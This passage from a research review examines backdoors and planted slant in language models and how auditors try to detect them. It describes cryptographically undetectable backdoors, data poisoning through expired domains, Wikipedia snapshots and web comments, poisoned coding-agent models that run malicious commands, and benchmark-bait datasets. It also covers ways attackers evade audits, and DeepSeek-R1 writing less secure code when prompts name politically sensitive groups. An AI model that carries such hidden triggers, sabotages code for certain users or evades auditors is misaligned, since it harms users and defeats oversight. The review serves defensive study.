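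Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to about 41%, but the models' MMLU scores fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. A low attack success rate after a defence doesn't show that the model is clean, because defenders can measure that rate only for triggers they know about.

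### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models, under assumptions from cryptography. The attacker in the proof controls the training, as a company does when it trains a model for a customer.

One type of backdoor uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds a model that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. In an image, tiny variations in brightness could encode the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally.

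A defender would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor by testing inputs. By the theorem, no efficient program that can only query the backdoored model will find even one input on which it differs from the original, except with negligible probability. This works for any classifier, as long as secure signatures exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this assumption. However, a defender who inspects the model's structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

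Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that use random Fourier features, in which the training program transforms the input with many random numbers and trains only a final layer on the result. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard because it is connected to problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and random weights, under a different assumption.

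These theorems show that no detector can work on every model if their assumptions hold. Ordinary backdoors can still be detectable, as many in TrojAI were. The theorems don't cover an attacker who can only poison data, and the construction that hides a backdoor from someone with the weights doesn't extend to large language models.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the correct answer for any number x is 3x, and a model is right on 99% of inputs but has a backdoor at x = 5. To find the answer for 5, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks about 45 and 40. The model answers 135 and 120, and the difference is 15, the correct answer for 5. If the random number makes each question look like a random input, the chance that the model gets either one wrong is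 at most 2%. The user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

The user doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor, or to see its weights. But the method works only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser's work with showing that removal could be a practical alternative to detection, but the proofs cover much simpler tasks than most of those in TrojAI. The summary of a news article can't be calculated from the summaries of two random articles, so this method can't repair a spun model.

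## Can anyone detect a slant when no single output is wrong?

Many defences for classifiers, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, look for unusual patterns in the model's labels. They assume that the model picks from a short list of answers and that one of them is right. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a summarisation model has no such list. If a summary is cheerful about a company, the defender has no correct summary to compare it with, and may not know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else.

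The defender can still replace the name in the article and measure how much the summary changes, ask several models the same question, or compare the model's internal activity with that of a model they trust.

### Testing one name at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It relies on a spun model being unusually sensitive to one name:

1. The defender lists names that an attacker might care about.
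2. A program inserts each name into every article in a test set, and the suspect model summarises the original and altered articles.
3. A sentence encoder, which is a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, converts each summary into a vector.
4. For each name, the program averages the distance between the two vectors over all the articles. It then flags any name whose average is unusually large.

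In symbols, the average change for a name n over N articles is

D(n) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖e(θ(xᵢ)) − e(θ(xᵢⁿ))‖

where xᵢ is an article, xᵢⁿ is the same article with the name inserted, θ is the suspect model and e is the encoder.

Every name changes the summaries a little, if only because the name itself may appear in them. The program therefore compares the names with each other, using the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse and a threshold of 2.24. If the median change is 0.30 and the median absolute deviation is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.30 + 2.24 × 1.4826 × 0.02, or about 0.37. A name with an average change of 0.45 would have an index of about 5, so the program would flag it and treat the model as spun.

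The test doesn't measure sentiment, so the defender doesn't need to know what slant to look for. But it can't distinguish a slant from any other large change.

The researchers tried the test on three models with different spins, all triggered by "Twitter". The candidate triggers were 40 Fortune 500 company names that BART represents as single tokens. The test correctly identified the spun models and the trigger. "Facebook" also had a high anomaly index, which the researchers attribute to its similarity in meaning to "Twitter".

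The result for "Facebook" is a false alarm if the aim is to identify the trigger. But it could help a defender who had left "Twitter" off the list, because a related name would still show that something was wrong with the model.

This was a small and fairly easy test. "Twitter" was one of the strongest triggers for positive spin, with 69.5% of summaries positive, and a weak trigger such as "David Attenborough" would probably be harder to find. False alarms could also be common. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the threshold as a 97.5% probability that a name is an outlier, but the program tests many names at once. If the changes followed a normal distribution, a harmless name would exceed 2.24 about 1.25% of the time. With 40 harmless names, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9875⁴⁰, or about 40%.

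### Which names should the defender test?

The test can find a trigger only if that trigger, or something similar, is on the list. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this an important limitation. They assume the trigger is a naturally occurring word, such as the name of a person or organisation, because names are typical targets of propaganda. This narrows the search, but a defender could easily leave out the name of a new product or an emerging politician, which an attacker can also spin.

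A longer list also takes more computation, because the model has to summarise the whole test set again for every name. XSum has 11,332 test articles, so 40 names require about 450,000 summaries and 1,000 names more than 11 million. If the backdoor activates only when two names appear together, even the list of 40 gives 780 pairs to test. The defender can use fewer articles, but the averages will be less precise.

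Knowing whom to ask about makes a big difference in other audits too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Their fixed sets of test prompts revealed nothing until the auditors knew who the politician was.

### Can an attacker evade the test?

An attacker who knows about the test could train the model to write nearly the same summary with and without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that this would weaken the spin, because the test measures the change the attacker wants.

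One part of the training loss already keeps triggered summaries close to the human-written ones, and it has more effect when α is high and c is low. With α = 0.99 and c = 1, triggered summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.9, almost the same as for ordinary summaries. But the spin had disappeared, since only 40.8% of them were positive, slightly less than for the original model.

The argument is convincing for a strong, consistent slant, but the researchers based it on ROUGE scores and did not report running the test on these models. ROUGE can miss a change in tone, so a good score doesn't guarantee a small distance between the two summaries.

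An occasional slant is also harder to detect, because the test averages over all the articles. In the example above, a slant that adds 0.2 to the distance whenever it appears has to appear in about a third of the summaries for the name to reach the cut-off.

### Planting a negative opinion with 100 examples

In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) instead compared several models' answers to the same questions. The team, which had previously developed CROW, wanted a test for slants triggered by an idea or a person rather than a rare word.

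They first planted such a slant in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 100 question-and-answer pairs about a well-known public figure, whom they don't name, and 100 pairs on unrelated topics. All the answers about the public figure were negative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples and rated the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

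| Model | Average rating, public figure | Average rating, other topics | Negative answers about the public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

Even fewer negative examples may be enough. When Min and colleagues reduced the share of negative examples in Llama 3.1's training data from half to a quarter, without changing the total number, the gap between the two ratings barely changed, going from 1.4 points to 1.43.

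These gaps are between questions about one person and questions about other topics, so some of the difference might have existed before the attack. The researchers report that the original models behaved like models fine-tuned on shuffled labels, which suggests the negative answers caused the shift. But they don't give the original models' ratings for the public figure, so we can't tell how large the shift was.

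The planted slant was also fairly obvious, and a reader might notice it without any special test. About 87% of the answers about the public figure used dismissive hedges, such as "supposedly influential".

### Comparing the answers of different models

The audit that Min and colleagues designed, called RAVEN, looks for a model that always gives the same answer to a question when other models disagree with it. They used it on the four original models and GPT-4o:

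1. GPT-4o wrote 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla. The same public figure was one of the topics.
2. Each model answered every question six times.
3. GPT-4o-mini grouped each model's answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other.
4. If a model's answers were consistent enough, the program compared its main answer with those of the other four models. It flagged the answer if at least 60% of them disagreed, which in practice means three of the four.

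The program measures consistency with semantic entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The limit was 0.3. Six answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, but if one of the six differs, the entropy is already about 0.45. The limit therefore requires all six answers to mean the same thing. This explains why Min and colleagues got identical results with limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

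A suspicion score then ranks the flagged answers:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Both parts range from 0 to 100. Confidence is highest when all six answers agree, and divergence measures how many other models disagree and how strongly. A model with a confidence of 100 and a divergence of 75 scores 85, the lowest score the researchers count as highly suspicious.

RAVEN flagged only 14 of 1,800 combinations of model and question, or less than 1%, though those flags covered nine of the 12 topics.

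Some of the flagged answers look one-sided. Mistral consistently praised Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, while other models raised concerns about transparency. GPT-4o rejected a moderate climate policy, saying it would undermine scientists' urgent warnings, while other models discussed trade-offs. Mistral also denied that any philosophical arguments support uncertainty about vaccination. The other four models described such arguments, so this answer seems as much a factual mistake as a slant.

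The audit also flagged all four models with the planted opinion. It flagged between 71.4% and 100% of the questions about the public figure, with average suspicion scores between 86.5 and 91.7. Since 71.4% of the 30 questions on this topic isn't a whole number, some of these percentages may come from a smaller set.

### Why disagreement doesn't prove tampering

The original Llama 3.1 also produced a flag on the public figure, although nobody had planted an opinion in it. It gave consistently negative answers to a question about the person's public behaviour, while other models gave mixed ones. Its suspicion score was 85, only slightly below the average of 87.5 for the version with the planted opinion. The number of flags separates the two versions much better, since the original had only one on this topic. But a defender who saw only one high score couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered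 with the model.

Models can disagree for many reasons, including different training data and different rules about sensitive topics. Min and colleagues add that a model may drift towards an idealised version of a concept, which makes its answers unusually uniform. They therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and say that proving tampering would require other evidence, such as records of the training data.

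The majority may also be the biased side. If four models share a slant and the fifth gives a balanced answer, RAVEN flags the balanced one. RAVEN would miss a slant that an attacker had spread through web pages used to train several developers' models, because those models would agree with each other.

The comparison also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with each of two smaller models, the audit found 15 and 14 suspicious answers instead of 17, using a looser entropy limit. The smaller judges more often treated opposing answers as unrelated. A larger open model with 14 billion parameters found the same 17 as GPT-4o-mini.

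### Comparing activations with a trusted model

The activation-matching method that Haselhorst and colleagues developed compares a suspect model's activations with those of a trusted model at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model has generated any text. Because the method doesn't examine answers, nobody has to decide whether an answer is slanted.

The method can pick out prompts that are close to a backdoor's trigger but don't meet the condition for activating it. The trigger for the Voldemort backdoor is an obsession with Harry Potter. In the model with that backdoor, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above.

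Sampling text from the model would have revealed very little. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt to see whether the model had memorised its poisoned examples in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. Their score ranked it second of the 512, between two pieces of numerical text. That ranking makes the question much easier to find, but the question is harmless, so a person would still have to work out why it mattered.

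The backdoor most like model spinning made a model favour redistribution when a user claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. A group of prompts about education policy and a group from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about three standard deviations above average, so the method found each half of the trigger separately.

The ranking as a whole was less useful. Haselhorst and colleagues rated the ten highest-scoring groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are at the top in the right order. The policy backdoor scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 for Harry Potter. A random order would score about 0.02, so the method helps, but the auditor still has to read plenty of irrelevant groups.

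The defender also needs access to the suspect model's activations, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Like CleanGen in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, the method requires a second model without the backdoor, and its results depend heavily on which model is used. For two other backdoors in Qwen models, the ranking scored between 0.54 and 0.62 with a trusted Qwen model, but no more than 0.13 with a Llama model.

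An attacker could try to hide the backdoor by making the backdoored model's activations resemble those of a clean model. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this reduced its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor this way without sacrificing the behaviour. That may be too optimistic for a slant, because the version that still worked 48% of the time pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, where an auditor might not look. Someone spreading propaganda might accept that success rate, since even the original spinning attack changed fewer than half of the summaries that lacked the desired slant.

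### What should a neutral answer look like?

All of these tests need a baseline, and models treat people and topics differently even without an attack. Haselhorst and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base model. The two differed most on politically sensitive topics about China. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such difference, so the effect seems to come from Qwen's later training. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

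Summarisation models have similar differences. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) took about 240,000 news articles that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden and replaced the name with another president's. They tested four models that nobody had attacked, including a version of BART, the main model in the spinning experiments.

The three models that write their own sentences mentioned Trump less often than the other presidents, even though the rest of the article was the same. Most of the models were also more likely to use the title "Vice President" for Biden, including in articles from 2021, when he was president. The three models had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, which probably explains the mistake. A test that measures only how much a summary changes could wrongly flag this outdated title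 as spin.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) found the same problem with many more names. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, to classify the sentiment towards the politician. They chose sentences that made sense with any of the names, so an unbiased model would classify each sentence the same way whichever name it contained. Every model's answers varied with the name in every language.

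On average, the models rated sentences more positively when the sentences named politicians from the left or centre, and more negatively when they named politicians from the right or far right. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family, so a small clean model would be a poor baseline for a large suspect model. But this experiment measured how models classify sentences, and their bias could be different in text they write.

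Other models and human writers don't provide a clear baseline either. Alessa and colleagues found that most of the models tested changed the framing of the source in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, but one did so in 34.5%. Pastorino and Moosavi found that AI summaries often frame the news more than human ones do, so a model whose summaries differ from human ones may just be behaving like other models.

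The best baseline would be the same model before anyone could have tampered with it. Min and colleagues define the effect of a concept on a model as

Δ = P(the answer is in A, if the question mentions the concept) − P(the answer is in A, if it doesn't)

where A is a set of answers, such as all negative ones. A large Δ can occur without an attack, but a defender could subtract the original model's Δ from the suspect's. Suppose the suspect is 30 percentage points more likely to give a negative answer when a question mentions a certain senator, and the original was 20 points more likely. The later training would then account for the other 10 points. The defender would still have to find out whether those 10 points came from an attack or from ordinary fine-tuning, and many people who download a model have no earlier copy to test.

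An invented name could serve as a more neutral baseline for some tasks. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians with fictional people of the same gender, age and country, the models' answers varied less and were in most cases slightly more accurate. The substitution makes sense for classifying a sentence whose meaning doesn't depend on who the person is. It works less well for a news summary, because a reader may need to know that the person in the article is the president. Zhou and Tan leave open how an ideal summary should change when only the politician's name changes.

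## Have backdoors been found outside the laboratory?

It is hard to know whether anyone outside research has planted a backdoor, because a test may show that a model treats one name unusually without showing that someone made it do so on purpose. The model may have picked up the behavior by accident in training. A cheap way to poison a dataset may also exist without anyone having used it. To confirm an attack, investigators would need a working trigger and evidence that someone planted it deliberately.

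There is strong evidence that attackers could poison real training data, and some evidence that a released model writes worse code when a prompt mentions certain names. This evidence does not confirm that a criminal or a government has planted a trigger in a released model's weights.

### Poisoning data on the web

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60.

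The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. This was targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, but an attacker could plant a backdoor the same way.

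Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on copies of the site that it makes on fixed dates. It copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one just before it is copied. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit would remain in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

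Some of these attacks are now harder because six of the image datasets list a checksum for each picture, which the most popular download tool can verify. But a picture also fails this check if someone has only resized it or saved it in another format. When the researchers downloaded an older dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who required a match would lose about 60% of the available pictures.

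Wikipedia also makes up much less of the training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent pretraining dataset. Graf and colleagues therefore studied poisoning through the comment sections under articles and blog posts, which cover far more of the web.

They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of these pages. The poison survived on 71.9% of the pages when a program extracted their text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor or unsuitable text. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore about

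0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, the number that worked in the gibberish experiments.

The real number is probably higher. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account and others review comments before publishing them. The comments were also much shorter than the gibberish documents, averaging under 40 words compared with about 1,700 tokens.

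Some developers also use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. A slanted opinion may therefore be easier to get into training data than a strange trigger string.

### Poisoned models for coding agents

An attacker can also publish a poisoned fine-tuning dataset or a finished model that has been poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that either can make a coding agent run malicious commands. Microsoft's summary of the post describes what such poisoning can do but mentions no attack on real users, so it doesn't establish that one has happened. Three of the post's authors also worked on a laboratory demonstration of the same threat,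 published the same month.

In that demonstration, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on records of coding sessions. The trigger appeared in material that the agent read while working, and the payload was a command that the agent's software would run automatically. Across three coding tools and three payloads, the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 96.2%.

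The fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. A short round of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor. Some backdoored models scored higher than the originals on standard tests, so an attacker could truthfully advertise one as an improvement.

The backdoor almost never worked unless the poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Someone who read the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, but few people are likely to read every step of a long coding session.

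In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor by editing seven neurons in a model that had already been trained, so checking the training data can't show that a downloaded model is safe.

### Higher benchmark scores as bait

Developers often choose training data because it improves their results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this. In one, the attacker offers a poisoned dataset that raises a model's score on a well-known benchmark. In another, the attacker publishes a new benchmark with poisoned test questions and waits for developers to train on them, a known form of cheating.

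The researchers tried five versions of the attack on three tasks, using two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the data, depending on the task. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate was between 82.33% and 100%.

One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. The trigger was any text about AI, and the payload was the label "negative". This is a semantic trigger, so people would activate the backdoor just by tweeting about AI.

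A developer who wants to hide the cheating, or who thinks rewritten questions are acceptable, might have a language model write new examples based on the test questions, then delete any that are too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked after both steps, with an attack success rate of at least 90.33%.

The higher scores are not surprising, because for two of the tasks Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the same models before any fine-tuning. At least 90% of the new training data was clean, and those examples would probably have raised the scores on their own. But the attack depends only on the score rising, whatever the cause, because the rise is what persuades a developer to use the data.

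### Shortcuts that work like triggers

The natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe, such as a link between cows and grass, can work like triggers although nobody planted them.

Suppose that a tenth of the photographs in a dataset show cows, and that grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs but only 5% of the others. The probability that a photograph with grass shows a cow is then

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

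Training can therefore lower the loss by linking grass to the label "cow". Someone who discovered this link could get the model to label a dog "cow" by photographing the dog on a lawn.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem too, even though grass, unlike a planted trigger, appears in the test images. If those images come from the same source as the training images, relying on grass gives the right answer more often than not and can even raise accuracy.

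Reese and colleagues found that some methods for detecting planted trojans can also help developers find and fix these accidental flaws.

### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive names

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible example in a widely used language model. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

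The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different system prompts (instructions that come before the user's request). Some of these prompts said who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task. The model answered each combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. A second language model rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying insecure code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers.

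According to Lawfare, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of its answers when given no added context, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43%.

The 27.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The model gave 250 answers with each system prompt, so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers, about 20 more than expected at the original rate. Even if the system prompt made no difference, the highest of 121 such rates could be around six points above the average by chance.

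The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of the Uyghurs, Tibet or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. Several politically sensitive names are unlikely to have this effect by chance, although CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates for Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

These names behave like semantic triggers, with insecure code as the payload, but the effect is small. In the Tibet example, the added context made about a tenth of the otherwise secure answers insecure. The backdoor that Schuster and colleagues planted in a code-completion tool was far more reliable.

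CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may then have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and this may have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

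DeepSeek also trained a smaller existing model on R1's answers, and that model showed similar and often stronger effects. This suggests that such a bias can spread from one model to another through training data, as some of the slant did when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a clean model on spun summaries.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without external filters, the refusals must come from the weights. DeepSeek may well have deliberately trained the model to refuse, but developers commonly train models to refuse certain topics, so the refusals aren't evidence of a hidden attack.

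### Has anyone planted a trigger on purpose?

A poisoned model has learned what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a conditional instruction. This section doesn't count malicious code in a model file, which the model hasn't learned.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one likely case among the domains with more than ten images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no cases in LAION-400M. The search covered only one method of attack and two datasets. They also wrote that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

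At least one deliberately altered language model has been available to the public. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give a particular false answer and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The upload shows that someone can distribute such a model, but Mithril did it to demonstrate the risk.

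Propaganda is a more realistic source of deliberate slant. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, presents early evidence of "state-adjacent" propaganda in AI training data. Earlier investigations by DFRLab and other groups found Russian propaganda in the web search results that chatbots use. A chatbot's operator can block a website from those results, but can't block text the model has already trained on. Such text could slant a model's answers about a country or a war, but its presence doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger or even targeted AI. Developers collect so much of the web that propaganda written for people can end up in training data.

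The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful backdoor would be hard to find. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for their edited neurons. It caught 91.4% of the edited models but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If backdoors are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real cases. Still, attackers may have had little need for backdoors, since they can sometimes hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

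Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with the version it came from, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while their attack changes a few weights a lot. A slant added through ordinary fine-tuning might not stand out in this comparison.
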